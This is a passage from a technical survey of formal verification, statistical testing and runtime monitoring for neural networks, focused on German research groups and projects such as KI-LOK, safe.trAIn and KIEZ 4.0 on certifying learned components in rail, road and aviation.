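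The advantage of the quick check is that it processes 10,000 digits in about half an hour. Konstantin Kaulen's CIFAR-10 network for the same ε has a much higher certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN could run for far longer on each image.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the idea to closed loops. The method trains and verifies a barrier function at the same time instead of alternating between the two.

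### Comparing and choosing verifiers in Aachen

According to Kaulen and colleagues, RWTH Aachen University helped develop α,β-CROWN, but all members of the tool's 2025 competition team worked at the University of Illinois. RWTH is more involved in running the competition. Kaulen and Christopher Brix, both from RWTH, wrote the 2025 report with researchers from Munich and other universities.

Users cannot tell from a competition ranking which verifier suits their own network. König (2025) examined this problem in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a Leiden University thesis supervised by Holger Hoos, who now leads a group at RWTH Aachen. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user would, on 79 image classifiers with 100 images each. Each query had a one-hour limit, and the experiments took about 16 years of processor time and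 one year of GPU time.

These are the results of the five verifiers that run without a GPU, for 2,500 queries about ReLU networks in each column:

| Verifier | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of them | 1,913 | 972 |
| All of them | 42 | 0 |

Despite its strong results on digits, nnenum settled only 3% of the CIFAR-10 queries. Running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each settled 963 of these queries, while running Neurify alone for an hour settled 915. Some differences have simple causes, such as Neurify failing on many digit networks because it could not read their input format. Of the 972 CIFAR-10 queries that were settled, 946 ended with a counterexample, so the CIFAR-10 results mostly compare how well the tools find violations, not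 how well they prove properties.

König measured what each tool adds by calculating how many more queries would remain unsettled without it. Among three GPU verifiers, α,β-CROWN settled the most digit queries, 2,247 of 2,500, but it added nothing by this measure because the other two together had settled all 2,247. The measure can be unfair, since two tools that settle the same 100 queries each seem to add nothing. König therefore also used the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over all orders in which a user could add the tools. In the example of two tools, it credits each with 50 queries.

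The tools in the study date from around 2022, and α,β-CROWN's lead in recent competitions suggests that choosing between tools now matters less. However, most verifiers have dozens of settings that ordinary users leave unchanged. An automatic configurator can tune these by trying many settings on sample queries and keeping the best. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2022), in *Speeding Up Neural Network Robustness Verification via Algorithm Configuration and an Optimised Mixed Integer Linear Programming Solver Portfolio*, did this for the solver inside two verifiers and ran several complementary settings in parallel. The chosen settings may be poor if later queries don't resemble the samples.

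### Hardness results from Kassel

Verification remains hard in the worst case, whatever settings are chosen. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange at the University of Kassel proved the hardness result for networks with one hidden layer that is described in the section on proof methods. It holds even if the network has a single output and the specification consists of simple inequalities. They also proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-hard even if every weight and offset is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number, although these networks may have more than one hidden layer.

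The theorem about three values matters for quantised networks, some of which use only the weights −1, 0 and 1. Such coarse weights save memory but do not guarantee fast verification, because the network can still reproduce the effect of larger weights. For example, it can double a positive number x by copying x into two ReLUs and adding their outputs in the next layer.

Transformers can be even harder to verify. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study whether a given transformer accepts any input sequence at all, which is the same question a verifier answers when it looks for a counterexample. They prove that the problem is undecidable for transformers that calculate with exact numbers, a common definition in theoretical work, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such transformer, however long it runs.

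The problem becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real computers, but it is still NEXPTIME-hard for some classes of these transformers. This rules out an efficient general algorithm, whereas NP-hardness would do so only if P ≠ NP. In these theorems, input sequences can be arbitrarily long. An image classifier always receives the same number of patches, so the results do not contradict the successful proofs for small vision transformers.

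### Learned policies in Aachen and Saarbrücken

For a policy that chooses among a few actions, engineers can sometimes avoid analysing the network's weights. Joost-Pieter Katoen's group at RWTH Aachen develops Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely an event is in a model with known probabilities. Engineers can use it to check a learned policy as follows:

1. Write a Markov decision process, the kind of model that shields also use.
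2. Run the network in the starting state to see which action it chooses, and add all states that can follow. Repeat this for every new state. Only one action remains in each state, so the result is a Markov chain, a model without choices.
3. Set up one equation per state for the probability of an accident, and solve the equations.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses an icy bridge. The network drives on, and the robot reaches the other side with a probability of 90% and skids with 10%. After a skid, the network steers back to the middle. This works in 80% of cases, and the robot falls off in the other 20%. Let a be the risk of falling at the start and b the risk after a skid:

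a = 0.1b
b = 0.2 + 0.8a

The solution is a = 0.0217, so the robot falls off in about 2.2% of crossings, including those with several skids. Storm can also calculate the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. If stopping after a skid and waiting for help had a risk of only 5%, the lowest risk would be 0.5%. The learned policy's risk would then be more than four times that minimum.

The network can be large because the method only runs it, but the number of states is the main limit. A vehicle on a grid of 100 by 100 positions with 11 possible speeds in each direction already has 1.21 million states, and every additional yes-or-no variable can double this number.

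Researchers at Saarland University in Saarbrücken use sampling for models that are too large. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, let a neural network steer a car around a simulated racetrack on which its commands sometimes fail, and estimated its risk from random runs. To get within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate

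n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs, regardless of the number of states. For the icy bridge, that would be too coarse to distinguish a risk of 2.2% from one of 1.5%. An error of 0.1 points takes 100 times as many runs. The runs are independent and follow the model's probabilities by construction, which tests on real roads cannot ensure. The result is still only as good as the model.

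Another method from Saarbrücken can prove that a policy never reaches an unsafe state. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) group states by a few yes-or-no conditions. For example, the conditions "the obstacle is more than 10 metres away" and "the speed is above 5 m/s" give four groups. For each pair of groups and each action, a solver checks whether the network chooses that action in some state of the first group from which the action leads to the second. If no chain of such steps leads from a group containing a starting state to an unsafe group, the policy is safe from every starting state.

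Such a chain may be a false alarm, because its steps can start from different states within a group. Engineers or the tool then add conditions, such as a second distance, to separate these states. Twenty conditions can produce more than a million groups, and the solver has to analyse the network in each query. The method therefore needs small networks and suitable conditions.

### Stream monitoring on aircraft

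RTLola, which Bernd Finkbeiner's group in Saarbrücken develops, checks a system during operation. Engineers describe its sensor readings as streams, meaning sequences of values over time, and define new streams from them. A check that a drone receives at least five satellite positions per second looks roughly like this:

```
input latitude: Float64
output readings @1Hz := latitude.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count)
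trigger readings < 5 "position signal too slow"
```

Once a second, the monitor counts the readings from the last second and raises an alarm if there are too few. Other streams can compare two sensors or check whether the aircraft is still responding to commands. Before the flight, RTLola's compiler calculates how much memory the monitor will need, so the monitor cannot run out in the air. Unlike the activation-pattern monitors described earlier, RTLola does not need access to the network's internal values.

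The group worked with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on the ARTIS family of unmanned aircraft, first analysing flight logs and running monitors on a test rig. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) then translated the monitor into a circuit on a separate programmable chip, so the monitor cannot slow down the flight computer.

### Which methods have reached industry

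RTLola has come closest to use in a product. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team integrated it into electric aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter, from log analysis to test flights. Researchers from Aachen and BMW used Storm to compare designs for vehicle guidance systems, but they analysed how hardware failures combine, not the behaviour of a neural network.

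CORA, the training methods and the policy proofs are still mainly research tools. They require a mathematical specification and a model with few variables, which rules out most camera-based systems. RTLola also needs explicit rules, but it does not need a model of the whole aircraft or a proof about the network. A manufacturer can therefore start with a few rules about sensor signals and add more after each test flight.

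## German projects in rail, road, aviation and nuclear safety

Manufacturers mostly want approval for systems that interpret camera images, and the university methods in the previous section can rarely handle such systems. Several publicly funded German projects have therefore looked for evidence that an approval authority might accept. In the railway project KI-LOK, the partners tried proof, statistical tests and monitoring on the same task, so their reasons for choosing between these methods are unusually clear.

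### KI-LOK: obstacle detection for trains

The KI-LOK project ran from April 2021 to September 2024. The partners were the railway supplier Hitachi Rail (formerly Thales), the companies ITPower Solutions and neurocat, the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin and Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. Their main example was a camera system that recognises obstacles and signals in front of a shunting locomotive. When they started, they knew of no method for getting a learned component approved under EN 50128, the European standard for railway software.

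In *KI-LOK*, ITPower Solutions reports that incomplete specifications limited the classical methods. The company therefore considered formal methods and neuron coverage, among others, but neither proved effective for its task. It chose partition testing, which divides the possible situations into groups and tests each group.

ITPower calls networks non-deterministic, by which it means that a minimal change to an image can make a network fail a test it had passed. The company therefore wanted to measure how often a network fails across a group of situations.

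### From an ontology to a failure rate

To do this, testers need to know which situations occur and how often. ITPower and FOKUS developed a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) for the purpose. Großmann, Kharma and colleagues (2024), in *KI-LOK*, describe FOKUS's part of the work. The method has six steps:

1. Describe the operational design domain (ODD) as an ontology, a machine-readable list of everything that can occur, with its properties and relations. The top level of the KI-LOK ontology consists of the railway system, actors such as people and signals, the scenery, environmental conditions and the technical system. It is detailed enough to specify whether a person wears checked, flowered or camouflage clothing.
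2. Attach probabilities. These come from statistics or from common sense, and testers check them against data.
3. Generate abstract test cases, such as "a person beside the track, at night, in fog".
4. Find real images that match each case, or simulate them.
5. Run the network and compare its output with the right answer.
6. Stop when statistical criteria show that the tests have covered each aspect of the ODD thoroughly enough.

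Here is a small example with invented numbers. Suppose the locomotive works by day 80% of the time, and there is fog 5% of the time by day and 10% at night. This gives four groups. The testers run 1,000 tests in each and count how often the network misses a person:

| Conditions | Share of operation | Missed in 1,000 tests | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 76% | 2 | 0.15% |
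| Day, fog | 4% | 20 | 0.08% |
| Night, clear | 18% | 10 | 0.18% |
| Night, fog | 2% | 150 | 0.30% |

The contributions add up to an expected miss rate of 0.71%. Without the weights, the 4,000 tests would give a rate of 4.55%, more than six times as high. The table also shows that the network needs improvement on foggy nights, which make up only 2% of operation but cause 42% of the misses.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If fog occurs on 20% of nights instead of 10%, the miss rate rises to 0.99%, even with the same network and test results. A tester who estimates the frequency of fog from common sense can therefore be wrong about the failure rate even after thousands of tests.

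Real ontologies produce too many combinations to test each one. FOKUS therefore uses N-wise testing, which covers all combinations of a few conditions at a time, like the pairwise tests described in the section on testing. The ontology excludes combinations that make no sense. The method also prioritizes situations where statistical uncertainty and serious consequences add most to the overall risk.

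### Simulated trains

Few labelled images show people on railway tracks at night, and nobody can safely stage every dangerous scene. Großmann and colleagues found no suitable simulator, since most railway simulators are games. They built their own, Perception-Lab, with the game engine Unreal Engine 5.

A text file specifies the time of day, the density of clouds, rain, snow, fog and dust, the course of the tracks, and the positions of trees, people, cars and signals. The simulator then drives a virtual train through the scene and records images. It also records which object each pixel shows and how far away that object is, so nobody has to label the images. Testers can use the results to change the scene and search for conditions in which the network fails.

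In the tests, networks misread signals and reported poles and lamps that did not exist. Object detection failed completely under unusual lighting. Großmann and colleagues do not give failure rates, so the tests show that the simulator can find faults, but not how common they are.

The researchers could also use a generative model to redraw the simulated images more realistically, using the object and distance maps to preserve the scene. CycleGAN, an older method that can turn a summer picture into a winter one, added almost nothing because the simulator can change the season itself and keep the labels exact.

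The main argument for the simulated images is that networks trained on real images could process them successfully. This shows that the images are at least somewhat realistic. But the weighted failure rate also requires that a network miss people equally often in simulated and real fog. To establish that, engineers would need at least a sample of real images for the important groups.

ITPower also created test images from existing ones with metamorphic changes such as camera shake, different lighting and lens errors. These changes preserve the original label, so they reduce labelling work, but they can't add a person or a signal to the scene.

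### Robustness on railway images

FOKUS examined several methods for verifying image-segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "rail" to every pixel. It tried out one of these methods, randomised smoothing, which certifies a class for a pixel if the network assigns that class in more than a share τ of noisy copies of the image. Otherwise the method abstains.

With the formula from the section on testing, noise of σ = 0.25 and a share of τ = 0.75 give a certified radius of about 0.17. An image can have a million pixels. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% risk of being wrong, about 1,000 could be wrong. To limit the risk for the whole image to 0.1%, the simplest correction limits the risk per pixel to one in a billion. For a pixel that gets the same class in every copy, this raises the number of copies needed from 25 to 73. Pixels with mixed results need many more copies, or the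 method has to abstain.

Großmann and colleagues report results for two railway data sets, RailSem19 and Comic-Train. On RailSem19, abstentions and errors became frequent only with stronger noise, and the network recognised rails, especially the train's own track, more reliably than other objects. On Comic-Train, accuracy fell below 20% even for low values of τ, and the share of abstentions rose sharply to almost 100%. On both, the method abstained much more often than on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes.

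The researchers conclude that randomised smoothing can in principle work for railway images, but they worry that the radii are too small and the abstentions too frequent. A train whose perception system abstains on most pixels would have to stop or rely on another sensor.

Another FOKUS study examined attackers who do not have the product's network and instead create adversarial examples with their own, hoping that these also deceive the target. Quantisation, which stores the network's weights with fewer digits, made such attacks less likely to succeed. Some types of attack still transferred better than others, so quantisation alone is not a reliable defence.

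### What Düsseldorf proved

The Düsseldorf group has long used formal methods for conventional railway systems. With Thales, it modelled a specification for European train control and found more than 40 errors in it. In *KI-LOK*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) nevertheless consider classical formal methods unpromising for the core of obstacle detection. They argue that nobody can define mathematically what a correct detection is, and that it is difficult to prove anything non-trivial about a complex network.

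They therefore treated the network as a black box and modelled the system around it. Their model has three parts. The environment contains tracks, points, signals and obstacles. The vision part reports what the network recognises, and the control part decides whether the train moves. The main property has roughly this form:

if the train only ever moves forward after it has correctly recognised all signals, points, obstacles and the course of the track, then it never enters a dangerous situation

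The group proved this for reduced versions of the model, such as one in which the train has the signal positions in advance. The full model has too many states for model checking, which has to examine every state the system can reach.

The proof makes test results more useful, although it does not establish how often the network recognises everything correctly. If a shunting trip includes 20 recognitions and each is wrong in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, at most 2% of trips include an error, even if errors tend to occur together. If the proof covers the trip, the probability of a dangerous situation is also at most 2%. Without the proof, a fault in the control part could cause an accident even if the network had recognised everything correctly.

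The researchers simulated many random trips with the full model. They first set the probabilities of correct, wrong and missed detections by hand, depending on the distance to the object. These probabilities may not match how a real network behaves, so they later connected a real network to the simulation. The model selects an image for the train's current position, the network interprets it, and the control part reacts.

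### Checking the network's answers

Leuschel and colleagues also checked individual detections during operation. They adopted an idea from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called certified control, in which a learned component must supply evidence for a simpler program to check. The original system used lidar to determine only whether a large object was in the way.

The Düsseldorf version covers three shunting signals. In each, a black bar divides a white disc into two half-circles, and the angle of the bar gives the signal's meaning. When the network reports such a signal, a conventional image-processing program looks for the half-circles and measures their angle. If the program can't confirm the signal, it rejects the detection.

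When the images were good enough, the program distinguished the three signals in every test. It rejected some correct detections because the signal was too small or not centred in the image section, and it sometimes confirmed false ones. The researchers had pasted the test signs into pictures of railway lines, and such signs are probably easier to check than dirty or partly hidden ones. The researchers see little chance of extending the method to other signs and objects; a person's outline, for example, is more complex than a disc with a bar.

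A shield can reduce the harm from wrong rejections. If the signals' locations are known, it can stop the train whenever no signal is recognised where one is expected. In the simulation, the unaided network reported so many false stop signals that the train could hardly move. With the checker and the shield, it safely travelled much farther. The group deliberately used a network that made mistakes, so the size of the improvement does not carry over to a better one.

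The partners' views on formal methods differ less than they first appear to. ITPower wanted a way to test the network and did not need formal methods. FOKUS considers formal verification of learned components impractical or impossible in most cases, but it tried randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee. Düsseldorf agrees with FOKUS about the network itself, but found formal proof useful for the software that acts on the network's outputs.

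### How good is good enough?

An accurate failure rate is not enough for an authority to decide whether to approve a train. Großmann and colleagues ask what it means if a system reports 62% confidence that it has detected a person close to the track. Railway approval requires evidence that dangerous failures stay below a tolerable rate. According to Großmann and colleagues, nobody has yet provided this evidence for a learned component.

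The researchers propose requiring the system to react to critical situations at least as well as a human driver does in regular service. Tests might be able to show this. If drivers missed one signal in 10,000, for instance, about 30,000 representative tests without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the system is at least as good. But humans and networks make different mistakes, so a system could match drivers on average and still miss people whom any driver would see. The researchers conclude that comparing humans and networks still needs basic research.

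Another German project, HiDyVe, proposes using several networks for the same task. Leuschel and colleagues note that the combined failure rate can fall below the limit in the standard if the networks fail independently, but that networks trained on similar images are unlikely to do so.

### safe.trAIn: metrics in an argument tree

The project safe.trAIn began in January 2022 and dealt with a regional train that runs without staff on board. Its partners included Siemens, TÜV Rheinland and the Fraunhofer institute IKS. Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg's final report, *safe.trAIn* (funding code 19I21039N), belongs to this project, not to KI-LOK.

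The partners drew their safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which arranges an argument as a tree. The main claim stands at the top, smaller claims support it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. The Magdeburg group supplied metrics for the ends of the branches. A simplified part of such a tree could look like this:

| Claim | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the ODD. | Coverage | The share of relevant conditions that occur in the data |
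| The network locates people accurately. | Intersection over union | How well the marked area matches the real one |
| The network knows when it is unsure. | Calibration | Whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time |
| The train notices unfamiliar images. | Detection rate | The share of unfamiliar images that raise an alarm |

For the second metric, suppose a person covers 100 pixels and the network marks 120, of which 90 are correct. The two areas together cover 130 pixels, so the value is 90/130, or 69%. Averages of this metric can be misleading. If a network scores 90% for each of 99 people and misses the hundredth completely, the average is still 89%. The tree therefore has to include a reason why a metric supports the claim above it.

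The partners tagged the images with information such as weather, visibility, track section and available sensors. They could then search for gaps in coverage, for example a section of track with no pictures taken in snow. Magdeburg also developed ways to divide the possible inputs into regions and to concentrate tests on those where the network's behaviour is hard to predict.

Magdeburg led the work package on verifying AI functions, whose main results were these metrics and the division of the inputs rather than proofs about networks. The group began by reviewing formal methods, probabilistic methods and coverage criteria. It found no standard way to assess how well a network performs in unfamiliar surroundings, and no formal description of those surroundings. Many existing tools were also hard to fit into a safety process because engineers could not trace the tools' results back to the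 requirements.

### Rules for unfamiliar images

The group's most distinctive technical contribution is a detector for unfamiliar images that combines a neural network with written rules. For example, a rule could be that a certain shunting signal is always round. If one part of the system identifies an object as this signal and another identifies its shape as triangular, the detector raises an alarm. Engineers can read the rules and add new ones, which they cannot do with an ordinary detector.

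Strict rules cause false alarms when they have exceptions or when the network misjudges a shape. A later publication listed by Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg uses Markov logic networks, which give each rule a weight w. Other things being equal, a situation that breaks the rule once is e^w times less likely than one that obeys it, or about 20 times less likely when w = 3. Breaking one weak rule therefore need not trigger an alarm, but breaking several can.

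In another method, the group also trains the detector on unfamiliar examples generated to be hard for it to recognise. This improved detection and made the detector more robust to deliberate interference. Neither method solves the problem of familiar-looking errors described in the section on monitors.

The planned train also has alternative processing paths, which take over when the main network's uncertainty is too high. This resembles the Simplex architecture, but the switch depends on the network's own uncertainty, so it doesn't happen when the network's output is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

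### KI Absicherung: pedestrian detection

The car industry had already tried a similar approach in KI Absicherung, a project that Volkswagen led from 2019 to 2022, with pedestrian detection as its example. Its partners started from known weaknesses of neural networks, such as unreliable confidence values, sensitivity to small changes and poor performance in rare situations. For each weakness, they looked for a countermeasure and a metric to show whether it works. They used the results as evidence in a structured safety argument. Much of the data consisted of computer-generated street scenes, in which testers can vary one condition at a time.

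This lets assessors ask which weakness each metric concerns. Better average accuracy is weak evidence if the network still misses partly hidden pedestrians. However, the argument covers only weaknesses the experts have thought of, and it can't show that the list is complete.

### Aviation: predicting arrival times

The aviation project KIEZ 4.0 ran from September 2020 to December 2023. Its partners included Airbus, the German air traffic control organisation DFS, the Munich institute fortiss, the University of Stuttgart and three Fraunhofer institutes. *KIEZ 4.0* (Gannamaneni, Gala and colleagues, 2024) describes the Fraunhofer part. The question was how to certify learned components in aviation, where existing procedures rely heavily on code coverage.

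The researchers used a system that predicts the flight paths and arrival times of aircraft approaching an airport. Airports need these predictions to plan for early or late flights. The team followed the objectives in EASA's concept paper and assigned methods to them, including tests of data quality, adversarial attacks, estimates of uncertainty and techniques that explain the network's predictions.

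Arrival time predictions are much easier to test than obstacle detection, because the actual time is known after every landing. If the system gives each flight a time range that should contain the landing time in 95% of cases, about 50 of 1,000 flights should land outside their range. If 120 do, the system's ranges are too narrow.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also consider formal verification with existing tools impractical or impossible in most cases. They point out that neuron coverage does not by itself make a network more robust. They also see limits to testing, so their approach to certification combines several kinds of evidence, supported by test methods they developed.

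The project also considered systems that keep learning in operation, but only conceptually. Each update can invalidate earlier test results, so such a system would need constant monitoring and alarms.

DLR, whose work on ACAS X appears in the first section, also has an Institute for AI Safety and Security in Sankt Augustin and Ulm.

### Nuclear safety and explanations

The Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management (BASE) commissioned a study on AI in nuclear safety. Nuclear plants could use learned components for very different tasks, which would require different kinds of evidence. Engineers can specify the inputs of a component that reads a few pressures and temperatures, much as they can for ACAS Xu. But where they can state exactly when a reactor must shut down, a conventional program can usually apply the rule directly, and a network offers little benefit. A network that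 searches camera images for cracks would be more useful, but its inputs would be hard to specify, as in obstacle detection.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the abbreviation BSI with the British standards body, published a paper on formal methods and explainable AI. Explanations aim to show why a network gives an answer, whereas a proof shows which answers are possible. FOKUS investigated one such technique in KI-LOK, testing with concept activation vectors. It works like this:

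1. Collect images that show a concept, such as high-visibility vests, and others that do not.
2. Run the network on them and find the direction in its internal values that separates the two groups.
3. For new images of people, calculate whether a small step in this direction raises the score for "person".

If the score rises for 90 of 100 people, the network probably relies on vests and may miss people who do not wear one. Developers can then collect more pictures of people without vests. The result helps them decide where to test, but it does not guarantee that the network will be right about the next image. Someone also has to think of checking for vests.

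### Testing companies and generative AI

The partnership between TÜV SÜD and QuantPi, described in the section on safety cases, dates from October 2026 and also relies on statistical tests. The companies' claims for the method still need an independent check, comparing the failure rate predicted from the tests with failures in operation.

The Cyberagentur, a federal agency that funds cybersecurity research, runs the HEGEMON programme on evaluating large generative models for use in security. Even listing the situations such a model may face is hard. A shunting yard has a limited number of signals and weather conditions, but a user can ask a language model almost anything. Several different answers to the same question may also be acceptable.

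### Why the projects chose statistics

The rail, road and aviation projects relied mainly on tests and metrics for the networks themselves. The two obstacles that the Düsseldorf group named, the size of the networks and the lack of a definition of a person on the track, explain most of this choice. Faster verifiers may eventually handle larger networks, but they would not provide the missing definition.

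Statistical tests need a correct answer for each test image instead of a general definition, and they produce the failure rate that a safety analysis requires. However, developers have to justify which images they use, and they cannot use these tests to demonstrate the strictest safety level in railway signalling, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

Proof remained useful wherever the partners could state the requirement exactly. In KI-LOK, they could do so for the control software, which uses the neural network's output to determine whether the train may move.
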